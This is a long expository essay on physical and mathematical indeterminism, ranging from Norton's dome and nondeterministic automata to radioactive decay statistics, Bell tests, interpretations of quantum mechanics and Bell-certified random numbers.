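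Another response is to add a fourth law that excludes the dome. Norton points out that "determinism holds" is not enough, because it does not specify which of the possible motions happens. Nineteenth-century physicists might not have felt the need for such a law. Siméon Denis Poisson and Joseph Boussinesq studied similar equations long before Norton, but according to *The Norton Dome and the Nineteenth Century Foundations of Determinism* (van Strien, 2014), physicists then mostly treated determinism as something that theories presuppose. Philosophers now usually judge whether a theory is deterministic by its equations.

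Norton's row of infinitely many dominoes avoids doubts about the top of the dome. The dominoes get thinner and closer together, so the row has a finite length. The first domino falls because the second hits it, the second because the third hits it, and so on without end. If these falls take 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a second and so on, the collapse takes one second. A finite row would need a push on its last domino, but this row has no last domino, so it can collapse without a push. Newton's laws allow it to stand forever or to collapse at any time, and again give no odds. Norton notes that systems with infinitely many parts are routinely indeterministic, while the dome is a rare exception among systems with finitely many.

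### Machines with more than one next step

Computer scientists have used steps without odds since 1959, when Michael Rabin and Dana Scott introduced nondeterministic machines in *Finite Automata and Their Decision Problems*. These machines read a string one symbol at a time and then accept or reject it. Unlike a deterministic machine, which has one possible move in each situation, a nondeterministic machine can have several. It accepts the string if at least one sequence of allowed moves ends in acceptance.

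Suppose the machine has to recognise strings of 0s and 1s in which the third digit from the end is a 1. Whenever it reads a 1, it may guess that exactly two digits remain, and then check. Wrong guesses don't matter, because the machine accepts a string if at least one path succeeds. Rabin and Scott proved that a deterministic machine can always do the same job by keeping track of every state the guessing machine might be in, but it may need many more states. Here the guessing machine needs four states and the deterministic one needs eight.

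The definition gives the guesses no probabilities, and adding them changes what the machine does. Suppose a lock has a 20-bit password. A nondeterministic machine writes down twenty digits, each of which may be 0 or 1, and tries the result. It accepts because one of its 2<sup>20</sup> = 1,048,576 paths opens the lock. A machine that tosses a fair coin for each digit has the same paths, but it succeeds on average once in 1,048,576 tries. It would need about 727,000 independent guesses for an even chance of opening the lock. If the coins were biased so that each digit came out right nine times in ten, the paths would still be the same, but one guess would succeed 12 percent of the time.

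A probabilistic machine accepts if most of its paths do, weighted by their probabilities. Computer scientists usually require the probability of accepting to be at least two thirds when the answer is yes and at most one third when it is no, because repeating the run then makes errors rare. Suppose the question is whether the lock has any password. The nondeterministic machine answers correctly. The machine with fair coins accepts on one path in 1,048,576 if a password exists and on none if it doesn't, so most of its paths reject either way. Adding a source of randomness to a computer therefore does not make it a nondeterministic machine.

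The P versus NP question is about how much nondeterminism would help. A problem is in P if a deterministic machine can solve it in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input, and in NP if a nondeterministic machine can. *Dual proofs of the longstanding 'VP versus VNP' conjecture* (*Quanta Magazine*, December 2026) reported that the question was still open. In October 2026, however, OpenAI settled a question about coin tosses by proving that L = BPL, which means that randomness adds no power to computation with very little memory (Scott Aaronson, *The Mathocalypse*, October 2026).

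Programmers also leave out odds when they describe real systems. *Five Kinds of Nondeterminism* (2025), an issue of the software newsletter Computer Things, gives the example of a program that crashes if a random number is 0.001 or less. The formal description reads "either return a or crash", because someone who wants to rule out crashes needs to know only that one is possible. In another example, one part of a program raises a number from 1 to 4 in three steps while another part copies it at some unspecified moment, so the copy may be 1, 2, 3 or 4. The state of the computer may well determine which, but the description omits that state. A nondeterministic description is therefore not evidence that the system itself is undetermined.

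Some models alternate unspecified choices with random steps. The best known are Markov decision processes. For example, a message might travel by either of two routes, one of which loses one message in ten and the other three in ten. If the message is lost, the sender tries once more. The model does not specify how the sender picks a route, so there is no single probability of arrival. It is 0.91 if the sender uses the worse route both times and 0.99 if the sender uses the better one both times. It would be 0.96 if each route were equally likely on each try, but that is an extra assumption. Engineers who need a guarantee use 0.91 because the probability cannot be lower, whichever routes the sender picks.

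### Unknown odds and absent odds

People often don't know the value of a probability that does exist. In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty. Under risk, people can calculate the odds, as with dice, or estimate them from many similar cases, as a champagne maker can estimate how many bottles will burst. Under uncertainty they can do neither, and Knight thought this was usual in business, where each decision is too unlike earlier ones. Uncertainty in Knight's sense means that people cannot measure the odds, which leaves open whether any odds exist.

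In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described an urn in which the odds exist but the player does not know them. It holds 90 balls, 30 red and 60 black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single set of credences fits both preferences. Preferring red to black implies that red is more probable than black. But yellow wins in both of the other bets, so preferring "black or yellow" implies that black is more probable than red. People seem to choose the bets whose odds they know (one third for red and two thirds for "black or yellow").

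The urn still has a definite composition. If 20 of the balls are black, a well-mixed urn gives black two times in nine, and a player could find this out by drawing many times and putting the ball back each time, or by tipping the urn out. No such procedure would reveal the odds of the mass leaving the dome in the next minute, because Newton's laws and the state of the dome do not fix any. A gambler could still have a credence about it, but there would be no chance for that credence to match. (Whether undetermined human choices resemble the urn or the dome is a separate question.)

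Red, black and yellow are all possible whether the urn holds one black ball or fifty-nine, so the same three outcomes fit fifty-nine different distributions. Calling the draw nondeterministic only states which colours are possible, without the probabilities that a distribution would give.

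## Radioactive decay

Radioactive decay is undetermined on the standard account, like the motion of the mass on Norton's dome, but quantum mechanics gives its probability. A carbon-14 atom has about a 0.00012 chance of decaying in a given year, however old it is.

Radioactive decay changes an atom's nucleus, which is a cluster of protons and neutrons. Some combinations are unstable and eventually change into others. In alpha decay, the nucleus emits two protons and two neutrons bound together as an alpha particle. In beta decay, a neutron turns into a proton and emits an electron, or a proton turns into a neutron and emits a positron (a positively charged electron). Carbon-14, for example, becomes nitrogen through beta decay. In electron capture, the nucleus absorbs one of the atom's own electrons.

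Nobody has found anything that triggers these decays. According to quantum mechanics, two carbon-14 nuclei in their lowest-energy state are exactly alike, yet one may decay this afternoon and the other in twenty thousand years. The theory gives only the chance of decay per second. An alpha particle, for example, lacks the energy to climb over the barrier that holds it in the nucleus, but it has a small chance of appearing on the other side, an effect called tunnelling. That chance depends on the particle's energy and the shape of the barrier.

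### The exponential law

A carbon-14 nucleus that formed in the time of the pharaohs is as likely to decay in the next second as one that formed this morning, whereas a person of ninety is more likely to die within a year than a person of twenty. The law of radioactive decay follows from the fact that nuclei do not age as people do.

Let S(*t*) be the probability that a nucleus is still intact after a time *t*. To last for a time *t* + *s*, it must first last for *t* and then for a further *s*. If an old nucleus has the same prospects as a new one, the probability of lasting the further *s* is just S(*s*), so

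S(*t* + *s*) = S(*t*) × S(*s*).

If the probability of lasting one year is *q*, the probability of lasting two years is therefore *q*<sup>2</sup>, and of lasting *n* years *q<sup>n</sup>*. For half a year it is the square root of *q*, because two half-years must multiply to *q*. The only curve that fits all such cases is

S(*t*) = e<sup>−λ*t*</sup>,

where λ, the decay constant, equals minus the natural logarithm of *q*. For short times, λ is simply the chance of decay per unit of time.

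The half-life is the time after which a nucleus has a one-half probability of still being intact. It equals 0.693 ÷ λ, which for carbon-14 is about 5,700 years. After two half-lives a quarter of the nuclei remain on average, and after ten about one in a thousand. A nucleus that has lasted ten half-lives still has an even chance of lasting an eleventh.

Quantum mechanics implies a tiny departure from this law. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *What Can Actually Be Proved About the Einstein-Podolsky-Rosen Paradox?*, point out that the survival curve of an isolated quantum system starts out flat. The chance that the system has decayed grows at first with the square of the elapsed time, so the chance per second starts at zero. A new nucleus is therefore slightly less likely to decay than an older one, but for ordinary nuclei this stage is far too short to measure.

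### Unequal odds

A carbon-14 atom has a probability of about 0.00012 of decaying within a year and about 0.99988 of surviving. The entropy of that distribution is about 0.0017 bits, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin. Decay and survival are equally likely only over exactly one half-life. Over ten half-lives, the odds are about a thousand to one in favour of decay.

Waiting times are not uniform either. Half of carbon-14 atoms decay in their first 5,700 years, a quarter in the next 5,700 and an eighth in the 5,700 after that. For any one atom, each century is slightly less likely to contain the decay than the century before it, so the first century is the most likely.

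Some nuclei can decay in more than one way, and which way they decay is also random. Potassium-40 has a half-life of 1.25 billion years (Sprok, Fenyvesi and colleagues, 2024, *Preparation for Low-radiation Background and Long-term Decay-rate Measurements*). It turns into calcium about nine times in ten and into argon otherwise. Physicists call these shares branching ratios. Each route has its own decay constant, and the two add up to the total decay constant. In any short stretch of time, an atom is about nine times as likely to decay to calcium as to argon, whether it is new or billions of years old. The outcome of a decay has about the same entropy as a toss of the coin with a 0.9 chance of heads, which is 0.469 bits.

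People can turn these uneven odds into fair bits, as von Neumann did with a biased coin. *Quantum Random Number Generators* (Galvão, de Lima and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that compares two successive waiting times and writes 0 if the first is shorter and 1 if it is longer. Short waits are more common than long ones, but the first wait is as likely as the second to be the shorter of the two. The earliest generators based on decay, which used sources such as cobalt-60, produced only about one bit a second.

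### Counting many decays

Totals are much steadier than single decays. Suppose that a detector registers *x* particles on average in a certain interval. Divide the interval into a very large number *n* of slices, so that each slice has a chance *x*/*n* of containing a particle, independently of the others. The probability that every slice is empty is (1 − *x*/*n*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which approaches e<sup>−*x*</sup> as *n* grows. The same reasoning gives the probability of exactly *k* particles:

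P(*k*) = *x<sup>k</sup>* e<sup>−*x*</sup> ÷ *k*!

Here *k*! means *k* × (*k* − 1) × … × 1. This is the Poisson distribution. Its typical fluctuation is the square root of *x*, so a count that averages 100 typically varies by 10, or 10 percent, and one that averages a million varies by a thousand, or 0.1 percent.

Broggini, Di Carlo and colleagues (2026), in *RadioAxion results on the search for axion dark matter under Gran Sasso*, recorded about 4,100 gamma rays a second from a sample of americium-241. By the square-root rule, the count should vary by about 64, or 1.6 percent, from one second to the next. In 69 days they recorded about 25 billion, and a total of that size should vary by only about 0.0006 percent, even though no one could have predicted which nucleus would decay next.

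### Rutherford and Geiger's flashes

In 1910, physicists did not know whether radioactive decays were independent. A nucleus that emitted an alpha particle might have triggered decays in its neighbours, in which case decays would have come in bursts. Ernest Rutherford and Hans Geiger tested this in Manchester (Rutherford, Geiger and Bateman, 1910, *The probability variations in the distribution of α particles*).

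They put a small disk coated with polonium in an evacuated tube closed by a zinc sulphide screen, which flashes when an alpha particle hits it. The observer watched about a square millimetre of the screen through a microscope and closed an electric switch at each flash, which made a mark on a moving paper tape. After three to five minutes of counting, the observer rested for several minutes. The work took five days. Polonium decays noticeably over that time, so they moved the disk a little closer to the screen each day to keep the average number of flashes steady.

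They then divided the tape into 2,608 intervals of 7.5 seconds, which held 10,097 flashes, or an average of 3.87 per interval. The last column gives the predictions of the Poisson formula, which the mathematician Harry Bateman had derived for them.

| Flashes in 7.5 seconds | Intervals observed | Intervals predicted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57 | 54 |
| 1 | 203 | 210 |
| 2 | 383 | 407 |
| 3 | 525 | 525 |
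| 4 | 532 | 508 |
| 5 | 408 | 394 |
| 6 | 273 | 254 |
| 7 | 139 | 140 |
| 8 | 45 | 68 |
| 9 | 27 | 29 |
| 10 or more | 16 | 17 |

Rutherford and Geiger judged the agreement excellent and concluded that the particles leave at random. In 1911 E. C. Snow calculated that chance alone would produce a worse fit about one time in six. More than half of the misfit comes from the intervals with eight flashes, which were a third rarer than predicted. A deviation like this is to be expected in the worst of eleven rows, so it is no reason to doubt the formula.

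The observers noticed that the flashes came in clusters. Independent decays produce such clusters because short waits are the most common. At this rate the average wait is just under two seconds, but about 40 percent of waits are shorter than one second and about one in 170 is longer than ten seconds.

Whether an interval has an odd or even number of flashes is also close to a fair coin toss. Of the 2,592 intervals in the table with nine flashes or fewer, 1,302 had an odd number and 1,290 an even number.

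### Whether one decay affects the next

Shuffling the 2,608 intervals would leave the table unchanged, so the table cannot show whether a busy interval tends to follow another busy one. Detecting that requires tests of the order of events, like those that detect the coin that repeats its last result. *Tests for non-randomness in quantum jumps* lists several that physicists have used on decays, such as checking whether the chance of decay stays constant over short and long times, and counting how often successive waits keep getting longer or shorter.

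That experiment recorded when a single trapped ion jumped between energy states. On the standard account, these times are also undetermined. The physicists compared the entropy of the waiting times with the entropy that remained once they knew the previous wait. The remaining entropy would be lower if one wait helped to predict the next, but they found no such link. For nuclei, Galvão and colleagues cite analyses of long records of alpha decay, beta decay and electron capture, with half-lives that ranged over a factor of a trillion. The analyses found no correlation in any of the records.

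The detector can create correlations that the decays themselves lack. After each particle, a Geiger counter cannot detect another for roughly a ten-thousandth to a thousandth of a second. Its record is therefore missing very short waits between decays, and anyone who tested the record without accounting for this would conclude that one decay delays the next.

### The claim that decay rates follow the seasons

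In her doctoral thesis, Marie Curie compared the radioactivity of uranium at midday and at midnight and found no significant difference. A century later, Jenkins, Fischbach and colleagues (2008), in *Evidence for Correlations Between Nuclear Decay Rates and Earth-Sun Distance*, reanalysed two old sets of measurements. Physicists at Brookhaven National Laboratory had measured silicon-32 from 1982 to 1986, comparing it with long-lived chlorine-36 in the same detector. Germany's national standards laboratory had measured radium-226 for 15 years. In both records the count rose and fell once a year, roughly as the Earth's distance from the Sun changed, and was about 0.3 percent higher when the Earth was nearest.

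Jenkins and colleagues suggested that the Sun was affecting the nuclei, perhaps through neutrinos, which pass through almost everything. They calculated that unrelated data would match the Earth's distance from the Sun as well as the Brookhaven data did only about six times in 10<sup>18</sup>. Coincidence was therefore very unlikely, but temperature or humidity could also have been the cause, since both follow a yearly cycle. They thought the weather an unlikely cause because New York and northern Germany have different climates.

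Other records did not show the effect. *Evidence against correlations between nuclear decay rates and Earth-Sun distance* (2008) examined six other kinds of nucleus and found no annual variation, with upper limits of 0.06, 0.024 and 0.004 percent for its three sets of data. The largest check, *Evidence against solar influence on nuclear decay constants* (Pommé, Stroh and colleagues, 2016), used more than 60 series of decay measurements from 14 national standards laboratories, some of them spanning four decades. In the most stable series, any annual variation was smaller than 0.0006 to 0.008 percent, depending on the nucleus.

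Their best evidence is that the size of the annual swing depended on the instrument. A Belgian laboratory used eight detectors of the same type to measure a source containing both americium-241, which undergoes alpha decay, and europium-152, which decays mainly by electron capture and beta decay. On one detector the annual swing was 0.167 percent for americium and 0.161 percent for europium. On another it was 0.002 and 0.027 percent, both too small to distinguish from zero. If the Sun were changing the nuclei, the swing would depend on the nucleus and be the same on every detector. The German radium readings also suggest an instrumental cause, because their swing fell from 0.083 to 0.016 percent after the laboratory replaced the meter that measured the current.

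In *On the interpretation of annual oscillations* (2021), Pommé, Pelczar and colleagues re-examined the Brookhaven data. The silicon count peaked around 1 March, two months after the Earth is nearest the Sun, and was low when a weather station 22 kilometres away recorded warm, humid air. The electrons from silicon-32 crossed a few millimetres of air before they reached the counter, and damp or warm air changes how many arrive with enough energy to register. The weather matches the count only moderately better than the Sun's distance does (temperature accounts for 38 percent of the variation, and distance for 24 percent). Chlorine-36 counts in Ohio match the weather more closely, but only after the researchers shifted parts of the data and rescaled the swings. These comparisons make the weather a plausible cause, but the eight detectors are stronger evidence that the equipment was responsible.

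*Neutrino-Flux Variability, Nuclear-Decay Variability, and Their Apparent Relationship* (2022) still defends a solar influence against the standards laboratories, but the newest measurements do not support it. Broggini and colleagues ran their americium experiment under 1,400 metres of Italian rock, which blocks nearly all cosmic rays and their seasonal changes. They found no regular variation larger than about one part in 100,000 for any period between two seconds and 18 days. Earlier experiments in the same laboratory with other nuclei had ruled out variations of more than a few parts in 100,000 for periods of up to a year.

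A real seasonal effect of 0.3 percent would have surprised physicists, but it would only have made a carbon-14 atom's chance of decaying vary slightly with the time of year. The moment of decay would have been just as undetermined.

### Surroundings that change the odds

Some surroundings change an atom's chance of decay. In electron capture, that chance depends on how much time the atom's electrons spend at the nucleus, so squeezing or rearranging them changes it slightly. *Evidence for Time-Varying Nuclear Decay Rates* (2011) gives extreme pressure and chemical surroundings as examples. The usual case is beryllium-7, which decays only by electron capture. Its half-life is about 53 days and differs by around 1 percent at most between chemical forms. With no electrons to capture, a beryllium-7 nucleus is stable.

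Rhenium-187 decays much faster without its electrons. In an ordinary atom, it undergoes beta decay with a half-life of about 42 billion years, because the decay releases barely enough energy to expel an electron. Physicists in Darmstadt, Germany, stripped rhenium nuclei of all their electrons and kept them circulating in a storage ring. The electron created by the decay could then settle into the empty innermost shell, which takes much less energy than escaping. The half-life dropped to about 33 years, making decay in a given year more than a billion times as likely.

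Removing the electrons therefore changes the probability that a rhenium nucleus will decay within a given time, much as loading a die changes the probability of each face. Two bare nuclei in the same ring can still decay years apart, and the physicists could not predict when either would do so, just as they could not for a rhenium atom in a rock.

### What the counts cannot show

All these measurements would give the same results if the time of every decay were fixed in advance, as a computer simulation can show. For each simulated nucleus, the program takes a number *u* between 0 and 1 from a pseudorandom generator and sets the lifetime to log<sub>2</sub>(1/*u*) half-lives. A nucleus with *u* = 0.5 lasts one half-life, and one with *u* = 0.25 lasts two. The seed determines every lifetime before the simulation starts, yet about half the remaining nuclei decay in each half-life, and the counts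 from a large sample follow the Poisson formula. With a good generator, the tests would also find no correlation.

Sienicki and Sienicki prove that nuclei with preset lifetimes need not show ageing, even though each nucleus gets closer to its end every day. The nuclei that remain after one half-life are those with longer preset lifetimes, and if the lifetimes follow the exponential law, exactly half of these nuclei will decay within the next half-life. An observer who cannot see the lifetimes therefore finds that old nuclei are as likely as new ones to survive the next half-life.

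Rhenium rules out the simplest version of this idea, in which each nucleus has a fixed decay date. A nucleus due to last 60 billion years in a rock would almost certainly decay within a few centuries if stripped of its electrons. The counts do not rule out a more flexible version, in which each nucleus has a preset number and a running total that rises faster when its surroundings make decay more likely. The nucleus would decay when the total reached the number, which would reproduce rhenium's behaviour exactly. There is little reason to believe this, because no known property of a nucleus works this way, and the idea would explain only one thing that quantum mechanics does not, the moment of decay.

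Physicists call decay undetermined because the quantum mechanical description of a nucleus contains nothing that fixes when it will decay. According to Scientific American's *What Einstein Really Thought about Quantum Mechanics*, Einstein suspected that this description was incomplete. He compared a decaying nucleus to a dust mote that dances in a sunbeam because unseen air molecules are hitting it. Longer records of decays would look the same with or without such a hidden cause, so testing whether one could exist requires other experiments.

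## Whether quantum randomness is intrinsic

Long records of decays look the same whether or not the decays have a hidden cause, but measurements on pairs of particles can rule out a large class of hidden causes. The simplest of these measurements to describe use photons, the particles of light, and polarisers, which are filters like the lenses of some sunglasses.

### The odds for a single photon

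Each photon has a polarisation, a direction at right angles to its path. A photon that has passed one polariser always passes a second one set at the same angle, and never passes one set at right angles to the first. If the two angles differ by θ, quantum mechanics gives the photon a probability of cos<sup>2</sup> θ of passing the second. Quantum mechanics assigns each possible result a number called an amplitude, and under the Born rule the probability of the result is the square of the amplitude's size. Here the amplitudes are cos θ for passing and sin θ for not passing, and their squares add up to 1.

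A photon polarized at 45 degrees to a filter's axis passes through 50% of the time. At 30 degrees it passes 75% of the time, and at 10 degrees about 97%. On the standard account, nothing about the photon or the filter determines the result in any of these cases. So randomness can be intrinsic, meaning that no further fact about the earlier state would remove it, and still be far more biased than the rolls of a loaded die. The entropy of the result falls from 1 bit at 45 degrees to about 0.2 bits at 10 degrees.

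The Born rule alone does not show that the standard account is right. Like the simulated nuclei with preset lifetimes, photons could carry hidden numbers, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and pass a polarizer whenever their number is below cos<sup>2</sup> θ. This gives the right probabilities for single photons at every angle, but it fails for certain entangled pairs.

### Bell's argument

A laser and a suitable crystal can produce a pair of entangled photons, which have a single joint quantum state. In the simplest such state, each photon has an even chance of passing a polariser at any angle. But if the two photons meet polarisers set at the same angle, either both pass or neither does, however far apart they are. If the angles differ by θ, the results agree with probability cos<sup>2</sup> θ.

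In 1964 the physicist John Bell proved that no preset results can reproduce all the predictions of quantum mechanics, so those predictions conflict with the natural explanation that the photons left the crystal with matching results set for every angle. Most experiments use the CHSH version, which John Clauser, Michael Horne, Abner Shimony and Richard Holt published in 1969. Each side has two possible angles, and someone picks one on each side for every pair.

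| Left polariser | Right polariser | Results agree, by quantum mechanics |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 22.5° | 85.4% |
| 0° | −22.5° | 85.4% |
| 45° | 22.5° | 85.4% |
| 45° | −22.5° | 14.6% |

Preset answers cannot agree in the top three rows and disagree in the bottom one. If they agree in the top two rows, the right photon has the same answer at both of its angles, and the left photon shares this answer at 0°. If they also agree in the third row, the left photon has the same answer at 45° too. All four answers are then the same, so they also agree in the bottom row. Preset answers can therefore meet at most three of the four requirements, or at most 75 percent on average, whereas quantum mechanics predicts 85.4 percent.

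The CHSH quantity, *I*, expresses the same gap on another scale. Each row's score is its rate of agreement minus its rate of disagreement, and *I* is the sum of the top three scores minus the bottom one. Preset answers give at most 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 2. In quantum mechanics each row contributes 0.707, for a total of 2√2, or about 2.83, the most that any quantum state allows. Rolling a separate die on each side would not get past 2 either, because the numbers rolled could be counted among the preset answers.

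The limit of 2 depends on three assumptions. The result on one side must not depend on the angle chosen on the other, the choice of angles must be independent of the preset answers, and each measurement must have a single result.

### Closing the loopholes

Early experiments found values of *I* above 2 but left two gaps. If the detectors missed many photons, the ones they caught might not have been typical, since preset answers could include going undetected at certain angles. If the two sides were close together, a signal could have passed between them. In 2015 three teams each closed both gaps in a single experiment. A team in Delft measured electron spins 1.3 kilometres apart, a distance that light takes about four millionths of a second to cover, and found *I* = 2.42 in 245 runs. Preset answers would produce a value at least that high with a probability of at most about 4%. Teams in Vienna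 and Boulder used photons and got results that preset answers would produce with a probability of less than one in a million.

Every such test still relies on some assumptions. Kavuri, Palfree and colleagues (2024), in *Traceable random numbers from a nonlocal quantum advantage*, list four: that no signal travels faster than light, that the settings are chosen independently of the devices, that the measured times and distances are correct, and that the recording equipment works faithfully.

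Bell's proof assumes that the measurement settings are independent of the particles' past state. This assumption is often called "free choice", but Esfeld's (2015) *Bell's Theorem and the Issue of Determinism and Indeterminism* argues that it doesn't require human free will. It can hold even if the settings and the past state are both fully determined, as long as whatever fixes one is independent of whatever fixed the other. Bell thought that even a deterministic machine could choose the settings, for example by checking whether the millionth digit of some input was odd, because that digit would be unlikely to matter for anything else. Landsman objects that if a computable rule picks the settings on even one side, a local theory can in principle reproduce the quantum results. Physicists have therefore looked for sources of settings that are very unlikely to have a common history with the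 particles. A 2018 test used the colour of light that had left distant quasars more than seven billion years earlier.

### What each theory makes of a result

*Bohmian mechanics is not deterministic* (Landsman, 2022) presents Bell's theorem as a conflict between four claims that cannot all be true: a hidden state determines each result, quantum mechanics predicts the statistics correctly, distant settings have no influence, and the settings are independent of the hidden state. The standard account, often called the Copenhagen interpretation, drops the first claim. On this account, a photon that passes a polarizer at 10 degrees had a 97 percent chance of passing, and nothing more specific was true of it beforehand.

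#### Bohmian mechanics

Louis de Broglie and later David Bohm, in 1952, kept determinism and gave up locality. In Bohmian mechanics, particles always have exact positions, and the wave function guides their motion. *The Distribution Postulate in Algorithmic Bohmian Mechanics* (Barrett, Chen and Lopez-Wild, 2026) gives the example of a particle entering a magnet that measures its spin, which has two possible results. The magnet splits the wave into a part that moves up and a part that moves down. If the wave is symmetrical and the two results are equally probable, a particle that starts in the top half of the wave goes up, and one that starts in the bottom half goes down. If quantum mechanics gives "up" a probability of 97 percent, the dividing line is lower, and 97 percent of the starting positions, weighted by the square of the wave's size, lead up. The starting positions for each result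 form a region like the basin of attraction of a die's face.

The theory must also postulate that the starting positions have this distribution, which the equations of motion then preserve. The postulate also explains why nobody can exploit the hidden positions. According to *Mind, Matter, and Freedom in Quantum Mechanics and the de Broglie-Bohm Theory* (2025), measuring a position more precisely would take an instrument that does not follow the distribution, and no such instrument exists in a world where everything follows it. Bohmian positions therefore can't be measured more precisely even in principle, whereas a die's twelve starting numbers are only hard to measure.

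Correlations in Bohmian mechanics can exceed Bell's limit because each particle's velocity depends on where all the others are at that instant, however distant. This fits badly with relativity, although the spread of positions prevents anyone from using the influence to send a message. *Quantum Confusions, Cleared Up (or so I hope)* (2023) also points out that any nondeterministic theory becomes deterministic if one adds variables that nobody can ever measure. That is a fair reason not to believe in Bohmian positions merely because they restore determinism. Bell valued the theory more for describing what happens without giving observers a special role.

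#### Many worlds

Hugh Everett proposed in 1957 that the basic equation of quantum mechanics, which is deterministic, always holds and that no other process changes the state. When a photon meets a polariser at 10 degrees, the joint state of photon, filter and observer becomes a combination of two parts, one in which the photon passed and one in which it did not. On the many-worlds view, both parts are real, the earlier state determines everything, and Bell's limit does not apply because no measurement has a single result.

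If both results are certain to occur, it is hard to say what the 97 percent means. It cannot be a count of worlds, since the theory does not describe a split into 97 worlds of one kind and three of the other. The physicist David Deutsch and the philosopher David Wallace argue that someone who accepts the theory and follows certain rules of rational choice must bet as if the Born rule gave probabilities. Critics doubt that someone who expects both results has to follow those rules. After the measurement but before looking, such a person can still be uncertain about which result occurred in their own world. Even complete knowledge of the earlier state would not help, because that state led to both results.

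#### Superdeterminism

Superdeterminists deny that the settings are independent of the particles being measured. In a proposal by the physicist Gerard 't Hooft, the state of the whole world develops by a fixed rule and determines both the angles of the polarisers and the results. Quantum mechanics then seems to exceed Bell's limit only because the pairs measured at each combination of angles are never a fair sample.

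Most physicists find this hard to accept, because the samples would have to be unfair in exactly the same way whether a person, a computer or an ancient quasar set the angles. Esfeld describes the initial conditions this would require as a conspiracy. Sabine Hossenfelder and Tim Palmer defend superdeterminism by arguing that a law could exclude the other combinations, so no special initial conditions would be needed. Such a law may be possible, but nobody has yet worked one out in enough detail to replace quantum mechanics. The same reasoning would also undermine ordinary experiments. For example, we could learn nothing from a drug trial if the patients' health secretly determined which of them received the drug.

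#### Collapse theories

Collapse theories make the randomness part of the basic law. In the version that Giancarlo Ghirardi, Alberto Rimini and Tullio Weber published in 1986, each particle has a tiny chance per second of collapsing, or suddenly becoming localised. This happens to a given particle once every few hundred million years on average. A detector contains so many particles that some collapse almost at once, which localises the rest too. Collapses are more likely where the wave is larger, and this produces the odds of 97 to 3. Two systems in the same complete state can therefore develop differently, as on the standard account, but the theory needs no special rule for measurements. Collapses would also disturb matter slightly, and experiments looking for this disturbance have ruled out some versions of the theory.

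Bohmian mechanics and many worlds predict the same results as standard quantum mechanics for every feasible experiment, so no measurement so far can decide whether the photon's passage was undetermined. Bell tests do rule out the kind of hidden cause Einstein imagined, which acts only where the particle is.

### Landsman's argument against deterministic theories

Landsman argues that hidden-variable theories are not truly deterministic even on their own terms. If an endless series of photons meets a polariser at 45 degrees, we can write 1 for each photon that passes and 0 for each that does not.

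1. According to the Born rule, the record is random, in the sense of incompressible, with probability 1.
2. In a hidden-variable theory, the value of the hidden variable in each run fixes the digit for that run.
3. If a deterministic theory supplied all those values, it would amount to a formula for the record.
4. Gregory Chaitin proved that no mathematical theory can establish more than finitely many digits of a random sequence.
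5. The values must therefore come from a source of randomness outside the theory.

He concludes that Bohm and 't Hooft have only moved the randomness from the measurement to the starting conditions. *Einstein's Worries and Actual Physics* (2026) likewise finds an "irreducible randomness" in the assumption that the positions were drawn according to the Born rule. Landsman adds that the problem disappears if the Born rule is only approximate. The physicist Antony Valentini holds that the positions may originally have had some other distribution and relaxed towards the present one, as a gas spreads out in a room.

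Bohmians reply that determinism never required a formula for the starting conditions. Detlef Dürr, Sheldon Goldstein and Nino Zanghì proved in 1992 that nearly all starting configurations of the universe, as weighted by the wave function, lead to results that fit the Born rule. Valentini considers this circular, since the weighting is itself the Born rule applied to the universe. Dürr and Struyve (2019) defend the proof as an explanation of the regular statistics of repeated experiments. Landsman objects that nobody had said what makes one particular configuration typical.

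Barrett, Chen and Lopez-Wild (2026), in *Algorithmic Randomness and Physical Typicality*, add a law that the universe's starting configuration is random in Martin-Löf's sense, which means that it passes every computable test based on the Born weighting. In their simplest model, each digit of a random sequence determines whether one particle in a row starts in the top or bottom half of its wave, and the spin results then repeat the sequence. They also prove, more generally, that any computable series of measurements in such a universe gives a random record. For repeated measurements on identically prepared particles, the frequencies are certain to approach the Born probabilities. The series must be computable because someone who knew every position could choose a direction for each particle that made every result "up".

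This seems a good answer to Landsman's main point. Step 3 treats "determined" as "given by a formula", but an earlier state can fix an event even if nobody could write that state down. Shen's number-doubling system, for example, is deterministic, yet it produces a random record if its starting number is random. Landsman is still right that the theory does not explain where the randomness of the starting point comes from. The new law does not explain this either, and no finite experiment could refute the law, because a random infinite sequence can begin with a million zeros.

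### Randomness that a Bell test can certify

A Bell test limits what anyone can predict, whether or not hidden variables exist. This is useful to a buyer who does not trust the maker of a random-number device. Testing the output cannot help, because the maker could have generated a patternless list in advance and stored it inside. But two separated devices with stored answers cannot exceed *I* = 2 in a Bell test.

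*Random Numbers Certified by Bell's Theorem* (Pironio, Acín and colleagues, 2009) turned this into a formula. The simpler of its two bounds assumes only that the devices cannot signal to each other. Any behaviour of two such devices is then a mixture of runs with preset answers, where *I* is at most 2, and runs in which each side's result is a fair coin toss, where *I* is at most 4. If an outsider knows the preset answers, and these runs make up a share *q* of the total, then *I* is at most 2*q* + 4(1 − *q*). The outsider guesses right in all the preset runs and half of the others, so the overall chance of a right guess is (1 + *q*)/2, which cannot exceed 3/2 − *I*/4.

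Quantum mechanics does not allow *I* to reach 4, so assuming that it is true gives a tighter bound. The probability of guessing one side's result is then at most

½ × (1 + √(2 − *I*<sup>2</sup>/4)).

At *I* = 2 the square root is 1, so the outsider may know every answer. At *I* = 2√2 it is 0, and nobody can guess an answer with more than a 50% chance of being right. Between these two values, the min-entropy, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability that the best guess is right, rises from 0 bits to 1.

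| *I* | Best guess, by quantum mechanics | Bits per run | Best guess, without signals | Bits per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| 2.414 | 86.9% | 0.20 | 89.7% | 0.16 |
| 2.828 | 50% | 1 | 79.3% | 0.33 |

The team tested the method on two ytterbium ions in vacuum chambers a metre apart. Only about one attempt in 50 million entangled the ions, so collecting 3,016 runs took a month. The results agreed in 78, 81 and 81 percent of runs for three combinations of settings, and in 20 percent for the fourth, which gives *I* = 2.414. At 0.20 bits a run, the 3,016 runs would yield about 600 bits, but Pironio and colleagues certified only 42, with 99 percent confidence, because with so few runs the true value of *I* could be lower. Allowing for that brings *I* down to about 2.04.

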